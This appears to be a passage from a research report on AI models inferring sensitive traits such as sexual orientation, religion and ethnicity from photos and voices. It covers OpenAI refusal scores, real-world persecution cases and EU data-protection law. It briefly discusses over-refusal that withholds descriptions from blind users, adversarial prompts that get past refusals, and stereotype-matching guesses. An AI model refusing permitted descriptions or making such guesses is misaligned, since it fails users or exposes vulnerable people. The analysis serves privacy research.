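OpenAI doesn't give the number of requests in the test, and a perfect score is stronger evidence when the test is larger. If a model fails on a share f of all such requests, its chance of passing n in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. A perfect score on 100 requests is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and a perfect score on 1,000 with up to about 0.3%.

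The choice of requests matters more. GPT-4V refused only 54.5% of Tömekçe and colleagues' plain questions. Most of these were about pictures without people, whereas OpenAI had focused its training on pictures with people. This probably explains much of the difference between the two tests' results, though the tests also used different questions.

OpenAI also measured the style of the refusals, counting only concise ones as correct. By this standard, the model improved from 7.5% to 50%. A longer refusal can still hint at an answer, as when a response in *Physiognomy Revisited* declined to judge orientation and then mentioned features associated with gay people. Scoring responses only as "refused" or "answered" would miss such hints.

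The results for identifying people are a useful comparison. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V could recognise celebrities, politicians and OpenAI's own employees in pictures. It then steered the model to refuse more than 98% of such requests and brought its accuracy down to 0%. The model may still have been able to tell faces apart, because a model that refuses every question scores 0% on accuracy even if it could have answered correctly.

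### Voices, and a score that mixes two behaviours

A recording of someone speaking raises the same problem. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's report on a model that could listen and talk, divides inferences about speakers into two categories. "Ungrounded inference" covers traits that nobody could determine from the audio alone, which OpenAI says include race, occupation, religious beliefs, political attributes, intelligence, gender identity, criminal history and "sexual preference". "Sensitive trait attribution" covers traits that someone could plausibly determine from audio, such as accent or nationality.

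OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for ungrounded inference and to hedge its answers to questions about sensitive traits. For example, the model should decline to say how intelligent a speaker is, but it should answer a question about the speaker's accent with a hedged reply, such as that the person sounds British based on the audio.

The boundary for voice differs from the one for images. In 2023 OpenAI treated race in images as a sensitive trait, separate from ungrounded inferences, presumably because it is often visible in a photograph. In the voice card, race counts as an ungrounded inference. This makes sense if the category depends on what the medium can show, but it means that refusal scores for voice and images don't cover the same traits.

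Hedging guards against overconfidence, but unlike refusal, it still gives users information from which they can infer sensitive traits. For example, if a model says "They sound like they have a Polish accent," a user who knows that most Poles are Catholic can infer that the speaker is probably Catholic.

GPT-4o's score for handling both categories correctly rose from 0.60 in an early version to 0.84 in the released one. Because OpenAI combined them, the model's actual refusal rate is unknown. If w is the share of test questions that call for a refusal, r the rate at which the model refuses those, and c the rate at which it correctly hedges on the others,

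combined score = w × r + (1 − w) × c

With equal numbers of both kinds of question, a model could score 0.84 by refusing every ungrounded question and handling 68% of the accent questions properly, or by refusing only 68% of the ungrounded questions and handling every accent question properly. The difference matters to someone worried about exposure, because the second model fails to refuse 32% of the ungrounded questions.

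OpenAI measured correct refusals and correct compliance separately when it tested speaker identification, meaning requests to name a person from their voice. The released model refused 98% of the requests it should have refused and complied with 83% of those it should have answered, such as naming the source of a famous quotation.

*The Model Hears You* (2025) reports an independent test that found stricter behaviour on gender. Researchers used 43 synthetic voices, 23 female and 20 male. Each voice admitted to breaking a school dress code in one scenario and talked about loving rock climbing in the other. The researchers asked GPT-4o for the speaker's gender with three plainly worded prompts, and it refused every time.

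GPT-4o refused because OpenAI had trained it to, not because the recording lacked the information, since listeners can usually tell whether a voice is male or female. The result is solid for synthetic voices, direct questions and this one trait, but GPT-4o might refuse less consistently when asked about religion or sexual orientation.

OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4o's safety behaviour varied with the speaker, using 27 English voice samples from people in a wide range of countries, and found no variation overall. The test used general safety conversations rather than questions about the speaker's traits, so it is only indirect evidence that the model protects all speakers equally. There is some reason to doubt equal protection with images, since GPT's refusals to edit faces varied with the race named in the request.

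### Ordinary and adversarial questions

The most informative figures come from the system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) again tested refusals with images, reporting scores at two levels of difficulty and comparing both models with the earlier o1. The adversarial questions were harder for the models to refuse correctly, though OpenAI doesn't describe how it wrote them.

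| Model | Ungrounded inference, ordinary | Ungrounded inference, adversarial | Identifying people, ordinary | Identifying people, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99% | 92% | 100% | 95% |
| o4-mini | 95% | 81% | 100% | 88% |
| o1 | 95% | 82% | 100% | 77% |

All three models refused every ordinary request to identify someone, but none refused every request for an ungrounded inference. A likely reason is that requests to identify someone are easier to recognise. There are a limited number of ways to ask who a person is, while a question that invites a guess about their character, work or private life can take almost any form.

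OpenAI had also changed how it taught models to refuse. It trained the o-series models, which reason at length before they answer, to consider its written safety policies as part of that reasoning. In principle this should help with questions that don't resemble any training example. The larger o3 did better than o1 on both levels of difficulty, but the smaller o4-mini did not.

A 99% refusal rate protects one person in one photograph fairly well, but it protects less against someone with a large collection of photographs. If o3 refuses 99% of requests and o4-mini refuses 95%, a person who asked an ordinary question about each of 10,000 photographs would receive about 100 answers from o3 and about 500 from o4-mini. The chance that o3 would refuse all of 100 independent requests is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

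When a model doesn't refuse, its answers may also be worse than random guesses. The same card contains results from BBQ, a text-only test of social bias. In its ambiguous questions, the text gives no basis for choosing between two people, so the correct answer is "unknown". o3 got 94% of these right, but when it chose a person anyway, about three-quarters of its choices matched the stereotype. The older o1 got 96% right, but 95% of its wrong choices matched the stereotype.

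If the models had chosen at random, about half of the wrong choices would have matched the stereotype. BBQ contains no pictures, so the result only suggests how models might treat photographs. But it fits the finding that image models consistently associate a certain facial appearance with being gay. When a model that almost always refuses does guess, it will probably base the guess on the stereotype.

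### The 2026 cards

OpenAI's main system cards have since moved away from this question. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) has no section on ungrounded inference. Its image tests cover hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content, and the flagship version, Sol, scored between 0.975 and 0.999 on them. The card's only bias evaluation is for "first-person fairness", which in the o3 card measured whether a model treats users differently depending on whether their names sound male or female.

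OpenAI introduced a method in this period for estimating how often a problem would occur in normal use. It took real user conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final answer to each, and used an automatic grader to count the violations. For harassment, the estimate was 8.6 violations per 100,000 conversation turns. The method would be well suited to estimating how often users upload a picture of someone and get a guess about them, but OpenAI left out every conversation that included more than text, so its results don't cover this.

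For voice, OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists "sensitive train identification", evidently a misprint for "trait", among the topics that red teamers covered, along with speaker identification and impersonation, but gives no number for it. The red teamers tested the models before any safety training and again in two later rounds. OpenAI reports that the early rounds led it to concentrate on areas such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, and that the models already complied with its policies in some other areas. It doesn't put sensitive traits in either group.

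The scored category that sounds closest is "personal data", on which GPT-Live-1 got 0.96 with real users' prompts and 0.97 with synthetic ones. OpenAI's card doesn't define the category, which could mean requests for someone's address or telephone number, so these scores are weak evidence about inference from a voice. GPT-Live models can also pass difficult work to other OpenAI models, in which case the answer reflects the other model's safety training.

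In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reused the image tests from earlier cards, which combine pictures with requests that OpenAI's policies disallow. OpenAI reports that Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. Like the Astra card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, have a section on vision in their model safety chapters but none on inferring traits.

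| Model | Date | Input | Score for ungrounded inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | September 2023 | Images | 100% refused |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Voice | 84%, combined with hedging on other traits |
| o3 | April 2025 | Images | 99% ordinary, 92% adversarial |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Images | None in the section on vision |
| GPT-Live | July 2026 | Voice | None, though a red-teaming topic |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Images | None in the section on vision |

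OpenAI doesn't explain the change. It has retired other tests because newer models scored too close to the maximum. That might justify dropping the ordinary questions, where the score was 99%, but not the adversarial version, on which o4-mini still failed about one time in five. The company has also devoted much more of its recent cards to cybersecurity, biology and the behaviour of models that act on their own.

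A missing score doesn't mean that the newer models answer these questions or that OpenAI has stopped testing them privately. The models that *Physiognomy Revisited* tested in the winter of 2025–26 still refused nearly every time when asked who was gay. But outsiders can no longer follow the trend from one release to the next, and they would have no published baseline for detecting a decline.

Even a new score might not be comparable with the old ones. For GPT-4V and o3, OpenAI counted refusals. For GPT-6 Astra, it measures "safe completions" by checking whether the response breaks OpenAI's policies, so a model can pass by giving a careful partial answer. This may well be a better way to train a useful model, but a high score would no longer mean that the model had declined to answer.

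### What a refusal rate leaves out

OpenAI's definition of ungrounded inference leaves out many of the inferences that would most reliably expose people, because it covers only those that the picture or text doesn't justify. If a photograph shows a box of HIV medication with the owner's name on it, the conclusion that the owner is being treated for HIV is well grounded, and a model could state it without failing a test of ungrounded inference. These tests therefore mainly measure protection against baseless guesses, though much of the privacy risk comes from guesses that have a basis.

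Whether a model can answer "what job does she have?" depends on the picture. OpenAI considers it a question that typically can't be answered from an image of a person, but GPT-4V matched 77% of the occupation labels on the Reddit pictures, which contained clues such as desks, tools and uniforms. According to its system card, o3 can crop and enlarge images and search the web while it reasons. These abilities help a model find and interpret such clues.

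A refusal rate also applies only to the questions in the test. OpenAI's other example, "who is more dangerous?", closely resembles the serial-killer question that GPT-4o answered for Lehr and colleagues, so a model trained to decline one question can still answer a similar one. Models can also answer requests that don't mention a trait, such as requests for character sketches. OpenAI's adversarial scores show that people who try to get around refusals sometimes succeed.

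A plain description can also let readers infer sexual orientation. "Two men in matching suits cut a wedding cake while guests applaud" doesn't state anyone's orientation, but most readers would infer it. A model can therefore refuse every direct question about the couple's orientation and still give a user everything needed to answer it. Preventing this would require the model to leave out ordinary visible facts, which would make it much less useful and would treat a same-sex wedding as something to hide.

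Refusals can reveal information about a trait if a model refuses at different rates for people with and without it. Suppose that 5% of the men in a collection are gay, and that a model refuses to answer for 90% of the gay men and 60% of the straight men (both refusal rates are invented). A refusal would then raise the chance that a man is gay from 5% to about 7%, and an answer would lower it to about 1%. The effect is small in this example and would disappear if the model refused at the same rate for both groups, but an average refusal rate doesn't show whether the groups' rates differ.

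OpenAI runs many of its recent tests on the model alone, without the classifiers and monitoring used in ChatGPT, so the published scores may understate how well the finished product resists misuse in the areas those systems cover. The company has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more dual-use requests, those with both harmless and dangerous applications, from users considered potentially high-risk. Two people can therefore get different answers from the same model, and a tester with an ordinary account sees only the answers that ordinary accounts receive.

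These protections don't extend to open-weight models by default. Developers can train these models to refuse, but anyone who downloads the parameters can train them further and run them without the company's monitoring. In the face-editing tests, Qwen refused no requests, and among the commercial models, GPT refused far more often than Gemini. A score for one OpenAI model therefore doesn't show how other companies' models will behave.

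People who don't trust strangers to use a model that refuses can try to remove the clues from a picture before sharing it. Hiding the face may achieve very little, since the best system in Yan and colleagues' album tests relied far more on text than on faces. Covering names, badges and documents would probably protect more people than blurring faces, but the person posting has to notice every clue. It also doesn't help with pictures that someone else has taken.

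### The cost to blind users

The strongest case against broad refusals comes from blind and low-vision people. From March to early August 2023, Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for them, tested Be My AI, which uses GPT-4V to describe photographs that users take with their phones. According to OpenAI, the test began with nearly 200 people and had grown to 16,000 by September, when they were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

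The testers repeatedly asked what the people they met looked like, who appeared in social media posts, and how they themselves looked in their own pictures. A sighted person gets this information by looking around in a public place or in a mirror. One tester wrote that descriptions of family members, some of whom had died, were "incredible".

In response to the complaint, OpenAI said it was designing a way for Be My AI to describe faces and other visible features without naming anyone, and that it hoped to find a way for blind users to identify people too. It weighed both aims against the privacy of the people in the pictures, the laws on analysing faces, and the risk that biases would affect the descriptions.

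An exception for one service is easier to defend than an exception for anyone who says they are blind. A general chatbot can't check that claim, so the exception would soon be open to everybody, whereas Be My Eyes is designed for blind and low-vision people. The arrangement also shows that refusal is a product decision, since the same underlying model can describe a face in one setting and decline to in another.

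Most of what the testers wanted to know, such as a person's hair, clothes, glasses or smile, is visible and doesn't require the inferences that cause the most concern. Sighted people can't see a stranger's sexual orientation, so a model that refuses to guess it withholds little from blind users that sighted people have. Age, race and gender are harder cases. People notice them at a glance and use them to work out who has entered a room, but OpenAI had classed age and race as sensitive traits, and GPT-4V refused most requests to identify such traits.

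Blind users also have more to lose from a confident mistake. One tester reported that the service had "very confidently" described an item that wasn't on a menu, an error a sighted user could have caught by looking again. Be My Eyes lets users switch to a human volunteer who can check a description, but a volunteer can't confirm a guess about a stranger's religion or health. The most useful model for these users would describe images in detail, indicate where it is uncertain and still decline to speculate.

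A single refusal score can't show whether a model manages this, because a model that refused to discuss people at all would get 100%. Measuring how often a model refuses too much requires a second set of requests that it ought to answer, as in OpenAI's test of speaker identification. In the o3 card, OpenAI reported both measures for image generation requests, using prompts it had chosen to be difficult. o3 avoided unsafe output slightly more often than GPT-4o (0.98 compared with 0.96), but it avoided refusing acceptable requests much less often (0.55 compared with 0.86). OpenAI has published no equivalent pair of figures for describing people in photographs.

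## Reports of harm, and who is most exposed

No confirmed case has come to light of someone using a vision-language model's guess about sexual orientation, religion or ethnicity against the person in the picture. Such cases could have gone unreported. If police picked out a man with a chatbot's help, for example, he would probably never learn how they chose him.

The evidence of harm comes from older, more specialised systems and from officials who make the same inferences without AI. In the table, "confirmed" means that documents or investigations support the claim, "alleged" means that critics make a specific but unproven accusation, and "hypothetical" means that the harm is a prediction.

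| Case | Material | What the system infers | Use | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur detection, China | Faces on camera | Ethnicity | Confirmed | Confirmed for the group, not traced to single scans |
| Dialect recognition, Germany | Asylum seekers' voices | Region of origin | Confirmed | Alleged |
| Speech screening, Maharashtra, India | Suspects' voices | Nationality | Reported in December 2026 | Hypothetical |
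| Face scanners at gay bars, San Francisco | Faces and identity documents | Nothing beyond identity | Confirmed, then partly stopped | Hypothetical |
| A government screening faces for gay people | Faces | Sexual orientation | Hypothetical | Hypothetical |

### Ethnicity and origin

In the clearest example, Chinese police used face recognition to look exclusively for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and keep records of their movements, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised by Hong Kong Free Press (2019). One city in central China ran the check 500,000 times in a month. *‘Automated racism’*, from The China Project, reports that almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought such technology since 2018. The *Times* reporter said police also screened for the faces of drug users and mentally ill people, though this may mean matching faces against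 lists of known people rather than guessing from appearance.

Later evidence suggests that these were not isolated purchases. In evidence to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, Healy (2021) attributed the spread of Uyghur detection to state policy, citing national standards and police tenders. Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police* describes evidence that systems from Dahua, a Chinese camera maker, sent police "real-time Uyghur Warnings", although the company had denied selling an ethnicity function. The OECD's *US Tech Firms' AI Systems Enable Mass Surveillance and Human Rights Abuses* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, cites an Associated Press investigation which found that Chinese police and military used AI outputs to target and persecute minorities.

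*Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms*, by the surveillance-industry research firm IPVM, describes a test report in which software by the Chinese company Megvii "passed" at determining ethnicity. The report doesn't mention where anyone deployed the software, so it is evidence that the software had this capability, not that anyone used it.

The buyers did not require high accuracy. Draft government guidelines from 2017 asked for only 70%, and IPVM expected serious errors because the facial differences are subtle and surveillance video is poor. In a city with few Uyghurs, most people flagged at that accuracy would not be Uyghur. A government may therefore adopt a tool that would fail a reasonable scientific test, especially if the people it wrongly flags have no way to complain.

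Authorities have also drawn inferences from voices. *India Is Using AI to Police Identity and Expel Minorities* (Maitra, 2026) reports that Germany's migration office has used a dialect-recognition tool called DIAS since 2017 to check where asylum seekers come from. Several other European countries and Turkey tested the technology and decided it was not "mature enough".

The Indian state of Maharashtra is going ahead with a similar tool, meant to help police identify suspected Bangladeshi migrants and Rohingya refugees from their accent, tone and choice of words. Gupta (2026), in *Maharashtra, IIT Bombay Plans AI-Based Language Tool To Flag Suspected Bangladeshi Nationals*, reports that in January the state's chief minister called it about 60% reliable. On a yes-or-no question, that is not much better than tossing a coin. Maitra gives 60% as the error rate, but the chief minister's version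 seems likelier, because a tool that was wrong that often would do better if police reversed its answers.

Prahaar (2026), a Marathi-language newspaper, reports that the state had adopted voice recognition for this purpose by December. It also reports 3,047 deportations over three years, but most of that period was before the tool was adopted, so the figure isn't evidence of its effect.

Maitra mainly worries that the tool will end up detecting religion, because Bengali Muslims who are Indian citizens often speak like people across the border, while Bengali Hindus in India tend to speak differently. Software would also misjudge speakers of the same dialect every time, while human experts' mistakes vary. This is a prediction, but a well-founded one, since India has already deported citizens by mistake without using AI and had to let them return.

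Police also act on wrong results from face recognition. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Those cases involve identification, which investigators can check against an alibi or a fingerprint, but the checks came too late to prevent the arrests.

*Why are face scanners popping up at these gay bars* (Hutt-Dixon, 2026) reported that several bars in San Francisco's Castro district had begun scanning customers' faces with a product marketed as a way to catch fake IDs. This case also involves identification, but it is sensitive even if no one's orientation is guessed from their face, because a record of visits to a gay bar is a far better clue. Two of the bars, Badlands and Toad Hall, paused the scans after an outcry, according to The Advocate's *San Francisco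 gay bars back off AI-assisted face scanning technology* (2026).

### Dating apps and seized phones

The closest precedent for sexual orientation involves very little technology. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a human rights organisation that works on freedom of expression, studied how authorities in Algeria, Egypt, Iran, Jordan, Lebanon, Morocco, Tunisia and Sudan find and prosecute LGBTQ people. Between 2019 and January 2024, it surveyed more than 5,000 people, interviewed 93 in depth and held 15 focus groups.

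Of the people surveyed or interviewed, 23% said police had entrapped them through an app. An officer sets up a fake profile, pretends to be interested, and draws the target into a sexually explicit conversation to use as evidence. The officer then arranges a meeting and makes the arrest. Police did this on dating apps such as Grindr and Hornet, and on WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram. In 53 reported cases, they used the same kind of lure to extort money or sex instead of making an arrest.

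Half of the interviewees said police had searched their devices, in some cases to "verify" that they were queer. Officers used violence to make 8% of interviewees, about seven people, unlock a phone with a fingerprint or face. This happened to every interviewee who had been in custody with such a lock switched on.

These percentages probably don't apply to all LGBTQ people in the region. Half the respondents belonged to groups that ARTICLE 19 considers highly marginalised, such as refugees, trans people and sex workers, and these groups reported the most arrests. The study covers police and, in Sudan, a paramilitary force, so it doesn't measure how often criminal gangs use the same lure.

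Police in these accounts look for suspects, then for confirmation, then for evidence. An AI inference from photographs could help them find suspects by suggesting whom to approach or whose phone to seize. It would be much less useful in the last step, because a score or a chatbot's opinion is weaker evidence than a man's own messages.

A vision-language model might be more useful to police once they have seized a phone. One Egyptian participant avoided exposure by disguising a dating app's icon and claiming to have forgotten the passwords to social networks, but a photo gallery is harder to disguise. In Yan and colleagues' tests on generated albums, models could work out relationships from clues scattered across many pictures, and an officer could ask a model to do the same with the photos on a seized phone. This use is hypothetical, but it would not require the model to identify sexual orientation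 from faces.

### Testing asylum seekers

In April 2015 a Nigerian man applied for asylum in Hungary, saying he feared persecution at home because he was gay. Officials found no contradictions in his account but rejected his application because a psychologist's report had not confirmed his sexual orientation. The psychologist had relied on projective personality tests, which involve interpreting a person's responses to ambiguous material such as inkblots.

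In case C-473/16, a Hungarian court asked the EU's highest court whether authorities may use a report based on psychological tests to check an asylum seeker's claim about his sexual orientation. The judges ruled that they may not. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *An asylum seeker may not be subjected to a psychological test* (2018) summarises their reasons. An applicant can't freely consent, because a refusal could count against him. The tests intrude on the most intimate parts of his life, and their reliability is "at best, only limited". They are also unnecessary, because trained officials can judge whether his statements are consistent and plausible.

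Under the ruling, authorities may still commission an expert report on a person's declared orientation if the procedure respects fundamental rights. They may not base the decision solely on the report or treat its conclusions as binding (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Case C-473/16 / Judgment*).

The judges were considering personality tests, so applying the ruling to AI is an extrapolation. But most of their reasoning would also fit an official who ran an applicant's photographs through a classifier. Higher accuracy alone would not make the practice acceptable, since the judges also objected to the intrusion and saw no need for the test. An official who analysed public photographs without asking for consent would avoid pressuring the applicant to agree, but the search would be hardly less intimate.

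The case also shows how easily an institution can mistake failing to detect a trait for evidence that the trait is absent, which would be a particular danger with AI. A man who has spent years hiding his orientation from his family and the police will have tried to remove every visible sign of it. An institution that used a model to look for such signs would tend to reject the applicants who had most reason to hide. The model's output for a Nigerian man might also depend on how well he matched clichés learned largely from Western pictures and captions.

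### Where the law makes exposure dangerous

As of May 2026, 65 UN member states, about a third of the membership, criminalised consensual same-sex acts, according to *Pride Month*, an update from ILGA World, an international federation of LGBTI organisations. The number had just risen for the first time in almost a decade, after Burkina Faso passed its first such law and Trinidad and Tobago reversed a ruling that had decriminalised same-sex acts. Senegal tightened its existing law, which set off a wave of arrests and violence.

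Seven UN member states prescribe the death penalty for same-sex acts, and the legal position is uncertain in five more, according to GCN's *Number of countries criminalising same-sex acts grew*, an Irish news report on the same data. The seven listed in 2024 included Brunei, Iran and Mauritania, according to MambaOnline's *Global LGBTI Equality*.

These totals count laws, not how often police enforce those laws. They also leave out some persecution under other laws. Since Russia declared the LGBTI movement an "extremist organisation", Russian authorities have raided dozens of clubs and charged people with extremism. A photograph taken in one of those clubs could endanger everyone it shows, whatever their orientation.

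### Correct guesses and wrong ones

A correct guess does the most harm to people who depend on secrecy. If a closeted man lives where the law punishes gay sex, anyone who works out his orientation can report him, blackmail him or tell his family. Elsewhere he may still lose his home, his marriage or his job. He can't easily report blackmail to the police, because he might have to explain what the blackmailer knows.

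A straight person wrongly identified as gay faces many of the same dangers as a gay person. Police may seize and search a man's phone, and neighbours may attack him before anyone looks for evidence. He can also be blackmailed if the accusation alone would ruin him. He can't disprove it, because even having a wife and children doesn't prove that he is straight.

The opposite mistake, labelling a gay person straight, is mostly harmless to someone hiding from the police but can be disastrous for an asylum seeker. A gay Nigerian man could face arrest at home if one system labelled him gay and deportation from Europe if another labelled him straight. The choice of threshold would probably make both problems worse, because police who want to miss nobody will accept many false alarms, while an asylum office that suspects fraud will require a high score before accepting a claim.

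Trans people can be harmed whether the guess is right or wrong. A correct guess can reveal that someone has transitioned. A wrong one can label a trans woman a gay man, which is no safer where police punish both groups. Every trans participant in ARTICLE 19's study reported police abuse. Official documents can add to the exposure. The US Supreme Court has allowed a policy under which new passports show the sex assigned at birth, so a trans traveller's passport may not match how a person or software classifies their face.

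For religious and ethnic minorities, the documented harm comes mainly from systems that sort people by group. Uyghurs come under closer surveillance when such a system identifies them correctly. In Maharashtra, a wrong result from a voice test could lead to the deportation of a Muslim citizen, particularly one without papers, since the police are supposed to check documents after the test.

The evidence is thinnest for young people, and no documented case appears to involve a parent, teacher or classmate using AI to infer a child's orientation. Still, teenagers usually depend on their parents for housing and money, they appear in many photographs taken by other people, and some are still unsure of their orientation. A confident guess could force a conversation a teenager isn't ready for, even if the guess later proves right.

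OpenGlobalRights, a human rights publication, points to another hypothetical harm, one that would affect whole communities. Queer people have long relied on shared vocabulary and signals that outsiders don't notice. If software learned to recognise these signals, even people it had never examined might have to abandon them.

### What social media users expect

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Through Their Eyes*, asked nine men and eight women in China what they thought vision-language models could infer from the videos they post. The researchers recruited participants through online posters, and 11 of the 17 were students. Each interview lasted about half an hour and used example scenarios and the participants' own videos. Two researchers then sorted the answers into themes.

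Fourteen participants mentioned that models could infer location or activities, and 13 mentioned age or gender. Fewer mentioned income (seven), occupation (five) or education (five), and many doubted that models could get these right without an explicit clue. One participant was "dumbfounded" when a model named their street from a photograph of a pigeon. Another said a model had displayed their name and where they had taken a photo, and suspected it of reading their photo album. An interview can't establish whether the model read the album, or whether the location came from data stored in the file.

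The most common fear, raised by eight people, was that someone would identify them and then harass or stalk them. Seven worried about scams or the sale of their data, and six about surveillance and profiling. Some also feared wrong inferences. One imagined that a video shot at the Batu Caves in Malaysia might lead a model to label them a local Indian who liked Buddhism, though the participant was mistaken about the caves, which are a Hindu site.

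Seven participants blurred or otherwise edited their material, and ten limited what they filmed or uploaded. Four doubted that such measures would work against advanced AI, and two valued them mainly for peace of mind. Ten wanted the platforms to detect risky details automatically and warn them before they posted.

The reported findings do not cover sexual orientation. The sample is too small and young to generalise the counts to Chinese social media users, let alone to closeted people. The study also measures what people believe models can do. Its most useful result is that people mainly worry about their address, so they may blur a street sign but leave in details that reveal their religion or who their partner is.

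### Does cheap inference change the threat?

Persecutors already have better sources of evidence than a guess from a face. People state what they are looking for on dating apps, and conversations there supply evidence that a classifier can't. The app companies also hold sensitive data, and Norway's regulator fined Grindr for sharing some of it with advertisers. If police already have a suspect, they can take his phone, so an AI guess based on his portrait would add almost nothing for police like those in ARTICLE 19's study.

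Entrapment takes an officer's time for each target and reaches only people who reply. A participant in Sudan described giving up dating apps out of fear once the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, began appearing on them. People who leave the apps still appear in photographs, and searching those is cheap, since GPT-4V cost two cents per answer on the Reddit pictures.

China's experience supports this concern about scale. Chinese identity cards already state the holder's ethnicity, so the police had an easier and more accurate method than face recognition. They bought the cameras anyway, presumably because cameras can check everyone who walks past without officers having to stop people and look at their cards.

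Sexual orientation is harder to infer, and confirming each result takes a lot of work. In a population of a million with a 5% base rate, a classifier with 80% sensitivity and specificity would flag 230,000 people, far more than any police force could bait one at a time. Police could instead bait only the highest scorers, or they could skip confirmation and treat the flag as proof. Skipping confirmation would be more dangerous for straight people, and the low accuracy that Chinese guidelines accepted for ethnicity suggests that some governments might do it.

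Easy inference may make a bigger difference to people without police powers than to police. A suspicious parent, an employer or a blackmailer usually can't seize a phone or run an undercover operation, but can upload an album to a chatbot or to an open-weight model that doesn't refuse. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants feared that "ordinary people" would be able to infer what once took expertise. These users would also be the least likely to appear in procurement records or police files, the source of most evidence about existing systems.

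## What European data protection law says about inferred traits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, governs what companies, public bodies and sometimes private individuals may do with information about an identifiable person. It also binds companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU, such as American chatbot companies. Police work falls under a separate directive.

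### The ban and its exceptions

*Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* bans processing data that reveals a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. "Processing" means almost anything an organisation can do with data, including collecting, storing, analysing and sharing it.

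The list in Article 9 leaves out many things that people would like to keep private, including home location and the other seven attributes in Tömekçe and colleagues' Reddit test. To process data about these, a company needs only a lawful basis under Article 6, which can be its own "legitimate interest". For the traits in Article 9, it also needs one of ten listed exceptions, which don't include legitimate interest.

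Two of the ten exceptions matter most here. The first is explicit consent, which has to come from the person the data describes, so someone who uploads a picture can't consent for the person in it. The second covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", such as a politician's party membership or a singer's announcement that he is gay.

### When a photograph is biometric data

An ordinary photograph of a face, such as a holiday picture on a phone, usually isn't biometric data under the GDPR. Article 4(14) limits the term to data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm the person's unique identification. Recital 51, in the regulation's preamble, adds that photographs meet this definition only when someone processes them by a technical means that makes such identification possible.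 The string of numbers that a passport gate computes from a traveller's face, for example, is biometric data.

A vision-language model turns a picture into numbers, normally to describe it rather than match it against other faces. Wang and Kosinski's dating-site classifier comes closer to the definition of biometric data, because they built it on a network designed to recognise people. But Article 9 covers biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely, and their classifier sorted people into groups.

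The biometric part of Article 9 therefore does not cover most attribute inference from faces. The AI Act partly fills this gap by banning some biometric categorisation. Under the GDPR, an inference about sexual orientation is still special-category data because of its subject, whether the model based it on a person's jawline or on a wedding invitation elsewhere in the image.

### Three rulings on inference

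The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has ruled in several cases that the list in Article 9 covers more than data that state a trait outright, such as a medical record or a party membership card. Three of these cases bear directly on sexual orientation or on wrong guesses.

The first, case C-184/20, came from Lithuania, which required people who received public funds to declare their private interests. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that the authorities published these declarations online, including information about the person's "spouse, cohabitee or partner". A man they had sanctioned for not filing a declaration went to court. The CJEU held in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) that publishing a partner's name can indirectly disclose a person's sexual orientation and therefore falls under Article 9.

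*Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025), from the privacy campaign group noyb, quotes the central passage. According to the judges, data can "reveal" a trait indirectly, "following an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing". This fairly describes how the systems in Yan and colleagues' album tests worked out who an owner's partner was.

In the second case, C-252/21, Germany's competition authority had objected to Meta's practice of linking people's visits to other websites and apps with their Facebook accounts. Visits to some of those sites, such as a gay dating service or a political party's page, can suggest a person's sexual orientation or political views. The CJEU's *Meta Platforms Inc. v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) treats collecting and linking such visits as processing special-category data if it can reveal a listed trait. The ban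 applies regardless of whether the revealed information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it.

This fits the ban's purpose, since a wrong label can be as dangerous as a correct one. A rule that protected only accurately labelled people would also let a company escape the ban by showing that its software didn't work.

The judges also read the exception for public data narrowly. Visiting a website doesn't make the visit public. Clicking a "like" button makes the click public only if the user has deliberately chosen settings that show it to an unlimited number of people.

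The third case, C-446/21, concerned Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb. Meta was showing him advertisements aimed at gay people. He had said at a public panel that he was gay, but had not put this on his Facebook profile. In *Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, an adviser's opinion written before the judgment, Rantos (2024) accepted that the remark might have made Schrems's orientation manifestly public, but argued that this didn't entitle Meta to use the information for personalised advertising.

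The judges largely agreed in October 2024. They held that even if Schrems had made his sexual orientation public, Meta could not rely on his statement to process other data about it that the company had gathered from outside apps and websites. By the same reasoning, a man who mentions his husband in an interview hasn't given companies permission to search his photographs for further evidence about his private life.

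### The Grindr fine

The longest dispute over what reveals sexual orientation took place in Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. The dating app Grindr had given advertising companies its users' advertising IDs, locations and other details, along with the fact that they used the app. According to noyb, software that Grindr had installed forwarded such data to more than 4,000 recipients.

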